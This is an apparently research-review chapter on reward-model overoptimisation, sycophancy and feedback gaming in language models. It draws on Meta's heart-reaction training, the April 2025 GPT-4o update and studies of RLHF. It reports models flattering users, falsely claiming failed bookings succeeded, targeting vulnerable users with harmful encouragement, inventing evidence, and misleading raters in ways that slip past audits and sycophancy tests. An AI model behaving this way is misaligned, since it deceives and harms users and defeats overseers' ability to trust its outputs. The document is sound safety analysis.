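### When very large errors are merely rare

Under a normal distribution, very large errors almost never happen. Kwa and colleagues study heavy-tailed error, meaning that the chance of an error larger than x shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve as x grows.

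For example, suppose the error exceeds x with probability 1/x², for any x above 1, and the distribution of value is unchanged. Among 10,000 replies, the largest error is typically around 100, while the highest value is about 4. The top scorer is then almost certainly the reply with the largest error, and its expected value is about 0.03, hardly better than a random reply's. Selection still helps with 16 replies, so going from 16 to 10,000 loses nearly all of the gain.

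Developers usually penalise a model for moving far from its old version, as measured by the KL divergence. This is the average, over the new model's replies, of the logarithm of how many times likelier each reply is under the new model than under the old one. The penalty can fail when the error is heavy-tailed. In the example, an error above 1,000 occurs once in a million replies. A new model that produced such replies once in a thousand would raise its average score by about 2, at a KL divergence of only 0.006, and almost none of that rise would be real value. When the error is normally distributed, the same rise requires a KL divergence of at least 1, and half of it is real value.

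Kwa and colleagues prove that, when the error in the score is heavy-tailed, some models have arbitrarily high scores and almost no distance from the old model, yet are no better than it. They call this "catastrophic Goodhart". The proof does not show that training will find such models. If the error is light-tailed and independent of value, weakening the penalty on distance from the old model can raise value without limit, provided that value has no upper bound.

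They also tested two open reward models by scoring tens of thousands of texts and searching for ones with extreme scores. The scores looked mostly light-tailed, which suggests the errors were too, but independence is doubtful in practice. A bounded score, such as the predicted probability of a thumbs-up, also rules out the catastrophic case. Counts of messages or minutes have no such bound, and a few very heavy users can dominate them, so they seem riskier targets.

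### Curves that rise and fall

Gao and colleagues measured how quality changes as optimisation continues. Asking people about every version would have cost too much, so they treated the score of a large "gold" reward model as the true quality. They trained smaller reward models on the gold model's choices between pairs of replies, then optimised GPT-3 models for the smaller models' scores, either by reinforcement learning or by taking the highest-scoring of n replies.

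The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy's score kept rising. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, the gold score followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here α sets the early gain and β sets how quickly the proxy's errors reduce it. Under the first formula, quality peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. Under the second, it returns to its starting level at about 2.7 times the peak distance. Gao and colleagues fitted the best-of-n formula on up to 1,000 replies, and it correctly predicted results for up to 60,000.

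Larger reward models and more training data made the decline milder. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Larger chat models gained less from the optimisation, but their quality peaked at almost the same distance from the starting model. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to the reward model scoring outputs outside the range of its training data.

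These experiments used models from 2022, and the gold model and its proxies came from the same family, so they may have made the same errors. The experiments also don't account for any difference between what raters choose and what they want.

Later work found the same problem in methods that train a chat model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected replies, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits these methods, with GPT-4's verdicts as the measure of quality. Correcting for length didn't stop the overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

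The 2022 study had no clear rule for how much data a given amount of optimisation needs. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\, K)}$$

Once K exceeds about log M, moving further from the old model adds no achievable gain and risks overoptimisation. Extra data raises the ceiling on achievable gain slowly. In this simplified form, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises it by only about 40%.

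Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and prompts from Arena. It explained 97% to 99% of the variation in peak quality when the labels had no noise. Growth in proportion to M, or to its square root, fitted far worse. But log M fitted almost as well as the rule, and slightly better for the smallest reward model with noisy labels, so it is more certain that growth is slow than that it follows this exact rule. They leave tests with human preferences to future work.

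### Training for hearts at Meta

Han and colleagues ran their experiment on heart reactions with real users. They chose hearts partly because of an analysis of retention, which they defined as using Meta AI 8 to 14 days after first using it. Among people with similar first-day use, those whose rate of giving hearts was 10 percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of returning. A similar difference in the rate of thumbs-ups went with 5% higher odds of returning, and one in the rate of thumbs-downs went with 7% lower odds.

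This is a correlation, and people who already like the assistant may both send hearts and come back. Even if hearts did cause people to return, the effect would be tiny. The most heavily trained version raised the share of messages given a heart from 0.1% to 0.128%, which by the same regression would raise the odds of returning by about 0.02%.

Training combined three reward models, with weights of 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety. The third predicted the chance of a heart reaction, P(Love), and only its weight differed between versions.

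| Measure | P(Love) weight 0 | P(Love) weight 0.1 | P(Love) weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average P(Love) | 0.0221 | 0.0260 | 0.0293 |
| Change in hearts, live test | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe replies on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Needless refusals on test prompts | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

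P(Love) still predicted hearts fairly well after this training. Its correlation with the live rate of hearts had been 0.95 for earlier versions, and it still ranked the three versions correctly. Its average rose by 18% and 33%, somewhat more than the rate of hearts did, but the live results are uncertain enough that the difference could be due to chance.

The losses were in qualities that hearts don't measure. For helpfulness, the difference of 0.25 in the reward model's score is more informative than the falls of 4% and 16% that Han and colleagues report, because the score's zero point is arbitrary and percentages of it mean little. If that difference were the same for every prompt, annotators would prefer the unchanged version's reply about 56% of the time. These results are hard to reconcile with the claim in the paper's introduction that training maintained helpfulness and safety, although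 the rise of 1.4 points in unsafe replies could be partly chance.

P(Love) also gave low scores to some correct refusals, because users rarely send a heart when the assistant refuses a request. The team tried using a safety classifier to filter such cases out of the training data, but this barely helped, so they left the data mostly unfiltered and relied on the separate safety reward to offset the bias.

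Hearts often come at the end of a conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely to receive one in the training data. The trained versions acted on this correlation, although saying goodbye earlier doesn't make a conversation better. The version with a weight of 0.1 answered one greeting with a farewell. The version with the highest weight overused closings such as "bye, sending love!", and when a user typed gibberish several times, it said goodbye each time. Both trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the unchanged one.

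The team had guarded against the better-known problem of reply length inflating the score, but this did not prevent the farewells. They checked that P(Love) correlated only weakly with length, and the length of replies changed by no more than 2%.

### Version 12 of Meta's chat characters

Nie and colleagues had a clearer failure with Meta's chat characters. Version 11 had raised engagement depth, the average use among people who used the characters at all, by 18.2%. On prompts from real users, the reward model preferred version 12's replies to its predecessor's 70.7% of the time, compared with 50% to 65% for successful versions. In version 12's live test, engagement depth fell by 2.9%, and the share of people using the characters hardly changed.

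There had been a warning before the release, when version 12 won only 43.7% of comparisons on internal traffic, which came from staff and contractors testing the characters. Nie and colleagues concluded that training had exploited errors in the reward model for user traffic. Emoji use had also jumped, and they later changed the annotators' guidelines and the training data to reduce it. But emojis can't be the whole explanation, because version 11 had also used many of them and done very well.

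The team now treats a large gap between the two win rates as a warning and keeps the win rate below 65%, with 60% as the ideal. Versions 13 to 15 stayed within these limits, and engagement grew again. This is weak evidence for the ceiling, because only one of the eight released versions failed, and better versions might have followed it anyway.

The ceiling also limits each step but not the total distance. If five successive versions each won 60% of comparisons with the one before, the Bradley-Terry model implies that the last would beat the original 88% of the time. Several steps within the ceiling can therefore go as far as one that exceeds it, unless new ratings correct the reward model along the way.

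### A small model that learns overnight

In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) studied what happens when a model keeps learning from its own work. A small language model shopped in a simulated store by day, and each night the system trained it on the attempts a judge had accepted. The study covered 127 simulated "lives" of up to a year, including some in customer service.

When the model's work was judged by the true outcome, the shopping score rose from 13 out of 100 to about 62 within a week and stayed there. When the model judged its own work, the score reached 55 after one week and fell to 27 after two. In five runs, each a year long, the model judged itself but also received the user's reaction. Scores in those runs peaked at an average of 52 and ended at 5.

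Kongsilp then used a separate model to read the users' reactions. This reader stayed fixed during training, so training the shopping model couldn't corrupt it. An early version of the reader scored polite remarks as approval. In one case, the assistant bought nothing, the simulated user thanked it for trying and left, and the reader gave this the top score. Three of five lives collapsed after a single night of learning from one to three such failures.

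A stricter reader, which first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict, kept four of five lives at 53 to 60 for two weeks. By day 60 they had dropped to between 9 and 22, although at most a tenth of their lessons were failures. They learned from about two attempts a day, while the lives judged by true outcomes learned from 20. Having so few lessons may explain the decline, but Kongsilp didn't test this by limiting the true-outcome lives to two lessons a day.

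In customer service, the simulated customers couldn't see whether the assistant had actually changed their booking. The reader interpreted their thanks correctly, but 80% of the lessons it accepted came from failed tasks. After training on these lessons, the larger of the two models completed 4% of test tasks, down from 23%. Training on true outcomes also lowered its completion rate, to 13%, perhaps because most of the successful lessons came from airline tasks and it got worse at the others.

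All the users were simulated, and the shopping model mostly learned to complete a purchase, so larger models with real users may behave differently. All the lives started at about the same level, so the first night is still informative. Of the 20 shopping lives that used a reader, seven learned from a failed attempt that night, and six of those seven ended at 3 or below.

### Penalties for moving away from the old model

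A KL penalty keeps a model near the outputs that people have rated. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, it worked like stopping training early. For a given distance from the original model, quality was the same with or without the penalty. They warn that this result may depend on their settings.

Meta used a KL penalty too, but it didn't stop the farewells. Raising the share of messages with "bye" from 0.72% to 2.8% requires a KL divergence of only about 0.017, if nothing else changes, while choosing the best of four replies produces a divergence of about 0.64. A penalty strict enough to prevent the farewells would therefore have blocked almost every useful change as well.

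Collecting new ratings as the model moves may work better. Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting a distance d into k rounds, each with a new reward model, would add

$$\beta\, d \log k$$

to the final quality. At the distance where a single round peaks, four rounds would more than double the gain. The calculation assumes that α and β stay the same from round to round, and it breaks down when the rounds become very short. Even then, the extra rounds wouldn't recover what the developer loses to noise.

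### Using several reward models

Averaging several reward models reduces noise if their errors are independent. In the best-of-16 example, averaging four models would raise the expected value of the winner from 1.25 to 1.58, close to the maximum of 1.77. If all four shared half of the error variance, it would rise only to 1.39, and even an unlimited number of models would reach only 1.44. Reward models trained on the same votes are likely to share errors, such as scoring farewells too highly. Aouad and colleagues cite Eisenstein and others (2023), who write in their title that such groups of models "mitigate but do not eliminate" the problem.

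Meta's three reward models measured different qualities, which should have made them more useful than three copies of one, but each had its own set of prompts. No helpfulness score directly penalised needless goodbyes on the prompts where training rewarded hearts. Han and colleagues suggest rewarding hearts only when the helpfulness score is also high. This would set a minimum helpfulness score instead of using a weighted sum. It might stop the goodbyes, but they haven't tested it.

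Correcting a reward model for a known bias isn't always enough. Nie and colleagues removed all emojis from replies before the reward model scored them, so that emojis couldn't increase the reward. The average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 during training. The model being trained was copying the style of earlier messages in the conversation, so the team began cleaning up the training prompts too.

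### Keeping one signal out of training

A signal not used in training can show how much of a gain is real. In the best-of-16 example, a second score with a new, independent error would average 1.25 for the winning reply, which shows that the first score of 2.5 was inflated. For version 12, the signals were the win rate on internal traffic and the live test. The team released the version to users despite its low internal win rate, so neither signal prevented the failure, but together they showed what had gone wrong.

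The held-out signal also has to measure something that the trained signal misses. Meta's most heavily trained version would have passed a live test that counted hearts. An audit of whether replies answered the question would have been more likely to reveal the farewells.

A held-out signal becomes less reliable with repeated use. If a bad version has a 5% chance of passing the test by luck and a team tries 20 bad versions, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. By selecting a version that passes, the team optimises for the held-out signal too, even though no model was trained on it. Using new test prompts for each version and limiting the number of attempts both reduce this risk.

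### Selecting training data with user signals

Partly because version 12 failed, Nie and colleagues use predicted user signals only to help select training examples. They rank several replies to each prompt, mainly by the annotator-based reward model, and keep the best one if its reward exceeds a threshold. They also hold the reward model's win rates below 70% at this stage. They give no controlled comparison with direct training on the same signals, so it isn't clear how much of the later improvement came from this change.

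Selecting replies by score is still optimisation, and each round favours replies that the score overrates. Han and colleagues trained their models by repeatedly choosing the best of four replies, and this was enough to produce the farewells. In Kongsilp's experiments, users' reactions decided which attempts the model learned from, and several lives still collapsed. Letting annotators' judgements dominate the ranking is probably the safer part of the Meta characters' method, because a reply that merely invites a thumbs-up then has to satisfy the annotators as well.

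## Models that flatter or deceive the people who rate them

A reward model can predict people's ratings perfectly and still reward a bad answer, because people sometimes approve of bad answers. Feedback gaming means raising ratings by influencing the rater instead of improving the output. One form is sycophancy, telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests.

The argument that training produces feedback gaming has three premises: training rewards approval, a model can raise approval without making its answers more valuable, and training leads the model to do so. If all three are true, a model trained on approval will come to influence the people who rate it, whether or not it intends to. For example, if users give a thumbs-up to "your flight is booked" and a thumbs-down to an error message, training makes the first reply more likely, even when no flight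 has been booked.

### Approval as one reward among several

Large developers train on more than approval, so the first premise needs qualifying. OpenAI says the things it considers when choosing reward signals include correctness, helpfulness, safety, agreement with its published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like the answers. An accuracy check can cancel what a model gains from a pleasing falsehood if it has enough weight. If flattery raises an answer's approval score by 0.3 and lowers its accuracy score by 0.1, training on a weighted sum of the two favours flattery once approval has more than a quarter of the weight. If the accuracy check misses the fault, any weight on approval is enough to favour flattery.

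### Whether people approve of flattery

Many people say they dislike flattery, which seems to count against the second premise. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested how people rate it. They first found that 11 widely used models endorsed what a user had done or planned to do 49% more often than people did. One set of questions came from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. In 2,000 cases where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time.

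In one of the questions, described by The Decoder, the writer had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The top-voted human reply said that visitors to a park without bins are expected to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o praised the writer's intention to clean up and called the lack of bins unfortunate.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the most realistic one, 800 participants recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot over eight turns. Half got a version that endorsed their actions about as often as leading commercial models do, and half got a version that disapproved. On seven-point scales, people with the endorsing version rated its answers 0.46 points higher for quality and were 0.61 points more willing to return to it. They also judged themselves 1.03 points more in the right and were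 0.49 points less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

In the other two experiments, participants imagined themselves in a written scenario and read one reply. The effects on their judgement were larger, at 2.07 and 1.55 points. Telling people that a reply came from an AI system lowered their opinion of it but didn't reduce its influence on them. When participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had read a disapproving reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an endorsing one.

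These results are better evidence that people reward endorsement than that it harmed them. The experiments had no neutral version, so people's dislike of disapproval may explain part of the gap in ratings. A crowd had judged the person to be in the wrong in the written scenarios, but nobody had judged the real conflicts, and some of those participants may well have been in the right. The researchers also measured intentions straight after the chat, so the results don't show whether anyone's relationship suffered.

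### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A user may enjoy one flattering reply but tire of a chatbot that flatters everyone about everything. OpenAI began releasing something close to such a chatbot on 24 April 2025, in an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of memory (details saved from a user's earlier conversations) and a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. The updated model flattered users, and by OpenAI's account it also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

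Offline tests of the update generally looked good, and users in small A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were mostly concerned about its tone and style and didn't name sycophancy as the problem. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, yet none of OpenAI's pre-release tests measured it, so the testers' impressions were the only reason to hold the update back. The company launched it because of the good results with users, and later called this "the wrong call".

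By the weekend, people were posting examples of excessive and inappropriate praise, according to Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* (2025). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the model too sycophantic, which suggests the problem started before this update. Late on Sunday the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time.

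OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (29 April 2025) blamed the model's sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback. A longer account on 2 May blamed a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately. Together, they had weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI thought users' votes had probably amplified the shift, since users sometimes favour agreeable answers. Memory made the sycophancy worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so generally.

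Changes that each pass on their own can easily fail when combined. If the primary reward takes 10 points off a flattering answer and each of three new signals adds 4, the answer still loses at least 2 points with any one or two of the signals, but gains 2 with all three. So it would be wrong to say that thumbs-up votes alone caused the problem. OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment, and neither post reports the most direct test, repeating the training without the votes and comparing the results.

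OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, give hands-on testing more weight, let volunteers try some versions early, and announce even small updates. The first post also said OpenAI would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction and let users choose among several personalities. Offering that choice could work against the other promises, because some users will choose the most agreeable personality.

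OpenAI has since retired GPT-4o. According to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT's yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report from October 2026, the company says GPT-5 reduced sycophancy by more than two-thirds compared with its predecessor. It also says its newer models follow its safety policies in about 99% of responses in long simulated conversations about self-harm, up from 86% for an earlier model. These are OpenAI's own figures, but outside researchers have also found improvement. A study from the City University of New York and King's College London found GPT-5.2 substantially safer than GPT-4o, and the nonprofit laboratory Transluce found GPT-5.6 Sol less likely to reinforce possible delusions. At least 13 lawsuits allege harm from GPT-4o, though the reported cases don't by themselves establish that the chatbot caused it.

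### Raters misled about correctness

The third premise, that training finds ways to raise approval without adding value, is open to doubt. Training can reinforce only what a model sometimes produces, so the model might learn flattery, which is common, but not skilled deception, which is rare. A model might also exploit its reward model in ways that any person would notice, as Meta's chatbot did when it said goodbye needlessly.

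*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether ordinary training makes wrong answers more convincing to real people. The researchers trained two models, each with seven billion parameters. One chose between two answers to questions about long passages and argued for its choice. They trained this model once with a reward model based on Arena's votes and once with a reward model based on careful judgements of similar arguments. The other model wrote programs. In a pilot study, people had checked programs with two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded this model for passing each problem's two easiest tests.

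They then asked 35 experienced readers and 10 students with programming experience to judge outputs from before and after training, without saying which was which. Readers had three minutes per question and programmers had ten, and both groups earned more for correct judgements.

| Measure | Questions, reward from Arena votes | Questions, reward from careful judgements | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
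| Rise in human approval | 9.4 points | 6.0 points | 14.3 points |
| Incorrect human judgements, before and after | 40.8% and 48.2% | 42.9% and 58.5% | 31.3% and 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs that people approved, before and after | 46.7% and 70.2% | 41.0% and 65.1% | 29.6% and 47.9% |

The models' accuracy barely changed. In the second column, people were wrong more often than if they had tossed a coin. They were trying at least as hard, since readers used their full three minutes in both cases, and programmers spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests.

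After training, the question-answering model argued for wrong answers more consistently and invented more plausible evidence, such as quotations with statistics. The programs became harder to read, so the students had to rely on their own tests, which many of the wrong programs passed. In one pair of wrong programs, the later one passed every test the students wrote but only 26.8% of the problem's full set of tests, compared with 58.3% for the earlier one.

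Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness. Those models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often, so the flawed reward seems to be responsible. In the programming experiment, the reward for passing two easy tests correlated with human judgements almost as well (0.59) as one person's judgements did with another's (0.63). This is a reason to take that result seriously, though it is the easiest to dismiss because such a reward practically invites programs that pass only easy tests. The result with Arena's votes matters more for developers, since many use such votes. The models were small, though, and it isn't clear how people with more time would have done.

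### Simulated users and the false booking

A model usually has little information about the paid annotators who rate it, but a user's messages and stored history give it information about the person who will vote. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studied what happens when a model trains on such votes. Language models played the users and cast the votes, because using real people would have been costly and possibly unethical. The model being trained was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which is small and had already had safety training. In each round, the team collected conversations and trained the model toward replies with especially good votes and away from replies with especially bad ones.

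| Setting | What the simulated users rewarded | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Support for a harmful wish, such as using drugs | Encourage the wish and leave out its consequences |
| Booking help | Any reply that didn't mention a failed booking | Claim success, ignore the error or discourage the trip |
| Advice on a risky action | A harmful choice that felt good at first | Leave out the risks, so that more users made that choice |
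| Political questions | Agreement with their views | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The booking setting is especially plausible because it needs no unusual users. Nobody in the conversation could see that the booking had failed, so anyone might thank the assistant, including a traveller who later arrives at the airport without a ticket. The advice setting is less plausible, and Williams and colleagues call it unrealistic.

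At first, all the simulated users rewarded harmful replies. For therapy conversations, the team then mixed two kinds of user. Background information suggested that some were gullible and dependent on the chatbot, and that others made their own decisions. Only the dependent users rewarded the model for encouraging harmful wishes. Even when they made up just 2% of users, the model learned to encourage their harmful wishes while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It also learned to do this when the background information didn't say they were gullible.

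Such a small group can matter because the training keeps only the best and worst conversations. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2026) describes the method as drawing 160 conversations per round and keeping the 10 best and the 10 worst. Two percent of 160 is about three conversations, and if all three earned top votes, they would make up 30% of the good examples.

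Williams and colleagues tried two main remedies. Mixing in safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but improved the model's scores on safety tests. They also had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but none of the four versions they tried was clearly best. In the booking setting it stopped the false claims, but the model learned to discourage people from booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. Filtering out visibly harmful conversations can therefore lead a model to stop telling lies that users would eventually discover and start manipulating them in ways they might never notice.

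The researchers also had a trained model write out its reasoning before replying. It almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user, and rarely stated a harmful motive. Written reasoning may not reflect how a model arrives at an answer, so these results aren't good evidence for or against intent. But they suggest that a developer who searches the reasoning for stated bad motives would miss most of the harmful advice.

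### Why a good average gives no protection

If a model can tell groups of users apart, it can give each group a different kind of reply. Let $p_g$ be a group's share of users and $A_g(y_g)$ its approval of the reply $y_g$. Average approval is then

$$\sum_g p_g\, A_g(y_g)$$

The reply given to each group affects only that group's term in the average, so the average is highest when each group gets the reply most popular with it. A group's size affects how quickly training finds that reply, but not which reply it is. Suppose 2% of users are vulnerable and respond as follows.

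| What the model does | Approval among the 98% | Approval among the 2% | Average approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives everyone honest advice | 80% | 50% | 79.4% |
| Encourages everyone's harmful wishes | 30% | 90% | 31.2% |
| Encourages only vulnerable users | 80% | 90% | 80.2% |

A model that couldn't tell the groups apart would do best by giving honest advice. If it can tell them apart, it gains less than a point by encouraging the vulnerable users, and the developer sees a small improvement. A random audit of 200 replies would include about four to vulnerable users. Even if the auditors failed all four and passed the rest, the version's pass rate would be 98%.

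The model also needs a fairly clear sign of who is vulnerable. With the figures above, encouraging a user's harmful wish raises expected approval only if the user is more than 56% likely to be vulnerable. Suppose 90% of vulnerable users write in a certain way. If 1% of other users do too, someone who writes that way is 65% likely to be vulnerable, so encouragement raises expected approval. If 5% of other users do, that likelihood falls to 27%, and honest advice earns more approval on average. The simulated users had unusually clear descriptions, so the 2% result may overstate the risk for real users who give less clear signs. Long histories and stored memories could make those signs clearer.

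### Larger and newer models

Williams and colleagues found similar increases in harmful behaviour with Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters. The closest independent replication is by Eshuijs and colleagues, who trained 11 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters in three of the four settings. They made half the users vulnerable and measured how much more harmfully each model treated the vulnerable users than the other users.

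The effect of model size depended on the setting. In therapy talk, larger models exploited vulnerable users less (the rank correlation between size and exploitation was −0.84). They exploited them more when giving advice on risky actions (0.81) and answering political questions (0.72). In therapy talk, the model played a life coach and received a description of the user's character. In the other two settings, it was a general assistant and had to infer from the user's writing what would please them, and larger models may be better at this. The larger models in therapy talk also found safe replies that the simulated users rated highly.

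The training method may explain part of the difference from the earlier study. Eshuijs and colleagues compared several replies to the same message, so a model could learn only from replies it already tended to give. Williams and colleagues picked the extremes from a large pool, where a rare harmful reply is more likely to be chosen. The replication doesn't show whether today's models would target a tiny minority of vulnerable users, since its models date from 2023 and 2024 and half of its users were vulnerable.

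*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) used newer models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, but a different reward. The model played the prosecutor in trials from London's Old Bailey court and was rewarded for making a simulated juror more confident of guilt. It was supposed to use only the evidence provided. When the juror started at 10% confidence, invented claims rose from about one per trial to more than six after 100 training steps. They also became more common in two tasks the model wasn't trained on, selling a house and giving nutrition advice.

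Logical arguments were also associated with larger changes in the juror's belief, so the reward didn't require dishonesty, but it didn't distinguish honest arguments from invented facts. As training went on, the models became worse at recognising invented claims when asked directly whether they were true. Some of the inventions were therefore probably errors that the reward had favoured and that the model couldn't identify as false. This fits an explanation of feedback gaming that doesn't assume intent. One weakness of this evidence is that the same language model played the juror and identified the invented claims.

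Competition between developers for the same audience could make the problem worse. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. GPT-4o-mini simulated an audience of 20 people who chose between competing messages, and the models were trained on the winners. A separate model checked the messages for misconduct, which increased in nine of ten comparisons even though the models were instructed to be truthful.

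The most striking figure, a 188.6% rise in disinformation in Qwen's social media posts, reflects an increase from 1.66% of posts to 4.79%. The same training lowered Llama's disinformation from 7.78% to 5.53%. The paper's summary also pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. The method with the larger sales gain raised deception by only 5.7%. The 14.0% rise amounts to about three more misleading pitches among 1,024 products. El and Zou checked one result with real people, who preferred the trained model's product descriptions in 56.2% of 925 comparisons, so gains with a simulated audience can carry over to a human one.

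### Sycophancy tests that can block a release

OpenAI's promised sycophancy tests would probably have caught the April 2025 update, which flattered people openly, but they may not catch a model that targets only a few users. When Williams and colleagues ran published tests for sycophancy and toxicity on their harmful models, the scores often barely differed from the original model's. The model trained with 2% vulnerable users showed no difference. Eshuijs and colleagues found that most safety tests didn't predict which models would later become harmful. The sycophancy score did predict this for advice on risky actions, where a model has to work out what the user wants to hear.

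A better test would give the model the same question from two users who differ only in how dependent or easily persuaded they seem. If the model endorses a harmful plan for only one of them, the developer has found targeting, even without knowing how common such users are. The test should use the kinds of conversation the model trained on, since it may have learned to respond to signs that don't appear in a public test. It should also include users who are right, because otherwise a model that disagreed with everyone would pass.

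Blocking a release doesn't repair the model. Wei and colleagues got the best balance of persuasion and honesty by combining instructions about acceptable arguments, a few honest examples and a penalty for dishonest ones. Training the model to recognise invented claims did not, on its own, reliably help.

### Experts who can overrule the numbers

The GPT-4o testers noticed something that the A/B tests missed, which is a good reason to let experts overrule favourable metrics, but it is a single case judged with hindsight. OpenAI hasn't published how often testers felt uneasy about versions that turned out to be fine, so it's hard to say how many good updates a veto would stop. It seems better for a tester's doubt to delay the launch until someone has turned that doubt into a specific test. In April 2025, the test could have compared how often the new and old versions praised bad plans.

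Experts are more likely to notice an odd tone than a convincing mistake. The programmers in Wen and colleagues' study could run the code and write their own tests, but still approved almost half of the wrong programs the model wrote after it was trained. Experts need more than a few minutes to check correctness, and they need reference answers or tests that weren't used to train the model.

### Separate scores for groups of users

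Breaking down a score by user group can be misleading if the score measures approval. In the example with 2% vulnerable users, harmful encouragement raises that group's approval from 50% to 90%, so a separate score for the group would make the harm look like a great success. The developer has to break down a measure that doesn't depend on users' votes, such as experts' judgements of whether the advice was safe. Setting a minimum score for each group would then prevent good results for the 98% from offsetting harm to the other 2%.

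A random audit needs about 5,000 replies to include 100 to vulnerable users. If the developer audited only replies to people whose writing suggested a 65% chance that they were vulnerable, about 155 would be enough. But the developer would have to know which signs the model responds to, and classifying users by how easily they can be persuaded creates sensitive data that someone could misuse.

Another option is to hide users' profiles and memories from the model when it trains on their votes. This would make users more like anonymous annotators, whose individual weaknesses a model can't target. But users' writing could still reveal those weaknesses, since it was the only evidence available to the models in two of Eshuijs and colleagues' settings. Hiding this information also wouldn't help with the failed booking, which no user can see.

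## Early approval, later outcomes and users who change

The traveller with the false booking would probably give the assistant a thumbs-down if the company asked for his vote at the airport. His case shows how a user's early approval can differ from his judgement after the consequences. People's preferences can also change after they have used a system for a long time. A man who asks an assistant for blunt criticism in January may prefer praise by June, and a score based on his June votes would count the praise as an improvement.

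### Rating advice after seeing the consequences

Someone who rates advice right after getting it has to predict how it will turn out, and the advice influences that prediction. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested a way to avoid this problem, called hindsight feedback. They trained small language models to advise on shopping, restaurants and courses. In the shopping task, the assistant could look up the features of three products, while a simulated customer knew only what he needed, such as a television with an 8K screen.

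The customer questions the assistant, then buys one of the products or nothing. A larger language model then simulates the outcome, for example that the new television lacks an 8K screen. A rater, also a language model, compares two such conversations only after this simulation and picks the one with the better service. The researchers train the assistant on these choices, with 10,000 comparisons for each task.

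Suppose the right television is worth 1 to the customer and the wrong one −1. A rater who thinks there is a probability b that the television is the right one expects a value of

$$b - (1-b) = 2b - 1$$

If the assistant falsely claims that the screen is 8K, b might rise from 0.2 to 0.9 and the expected value from −0.6 to 0.8, although the television is the same. A rater who has seen the outcome won't reward the claim. Liang and colleagues argue that showing raters a simulated outcome works even if the simulator makes mistakes, because nothing the assistant tells the customer can affect those mistakes. That removes the reward for lying about a product, but training could still favour advice whose results the simulator overrates. For example, if the simulator predicted that every café would succeed, training would reward telling people to open one.

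Liang and colleagues scored the true value of each decision as −1 for buying an unsuitable product and 0 for buying nothing. For a suitable product, the score was the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid. When they trained an assistant on immediate ratings, satisfaction rose steadily while true value fell below zero. In one conversation, the assistant claimed that two televisions had 8K screens when none did. Training with hindsight raised both satisfaction and true value, and the assistant trained this way said that none of the televisions was suitable.

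The researchers then had 200 people shop with one of two assistants and rate it twice, before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement.

| Measure | Assistant trained on immediate ratings | Assistant trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the decision (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
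| Regret rate, based on buyers returning the product | 64% | 23% |

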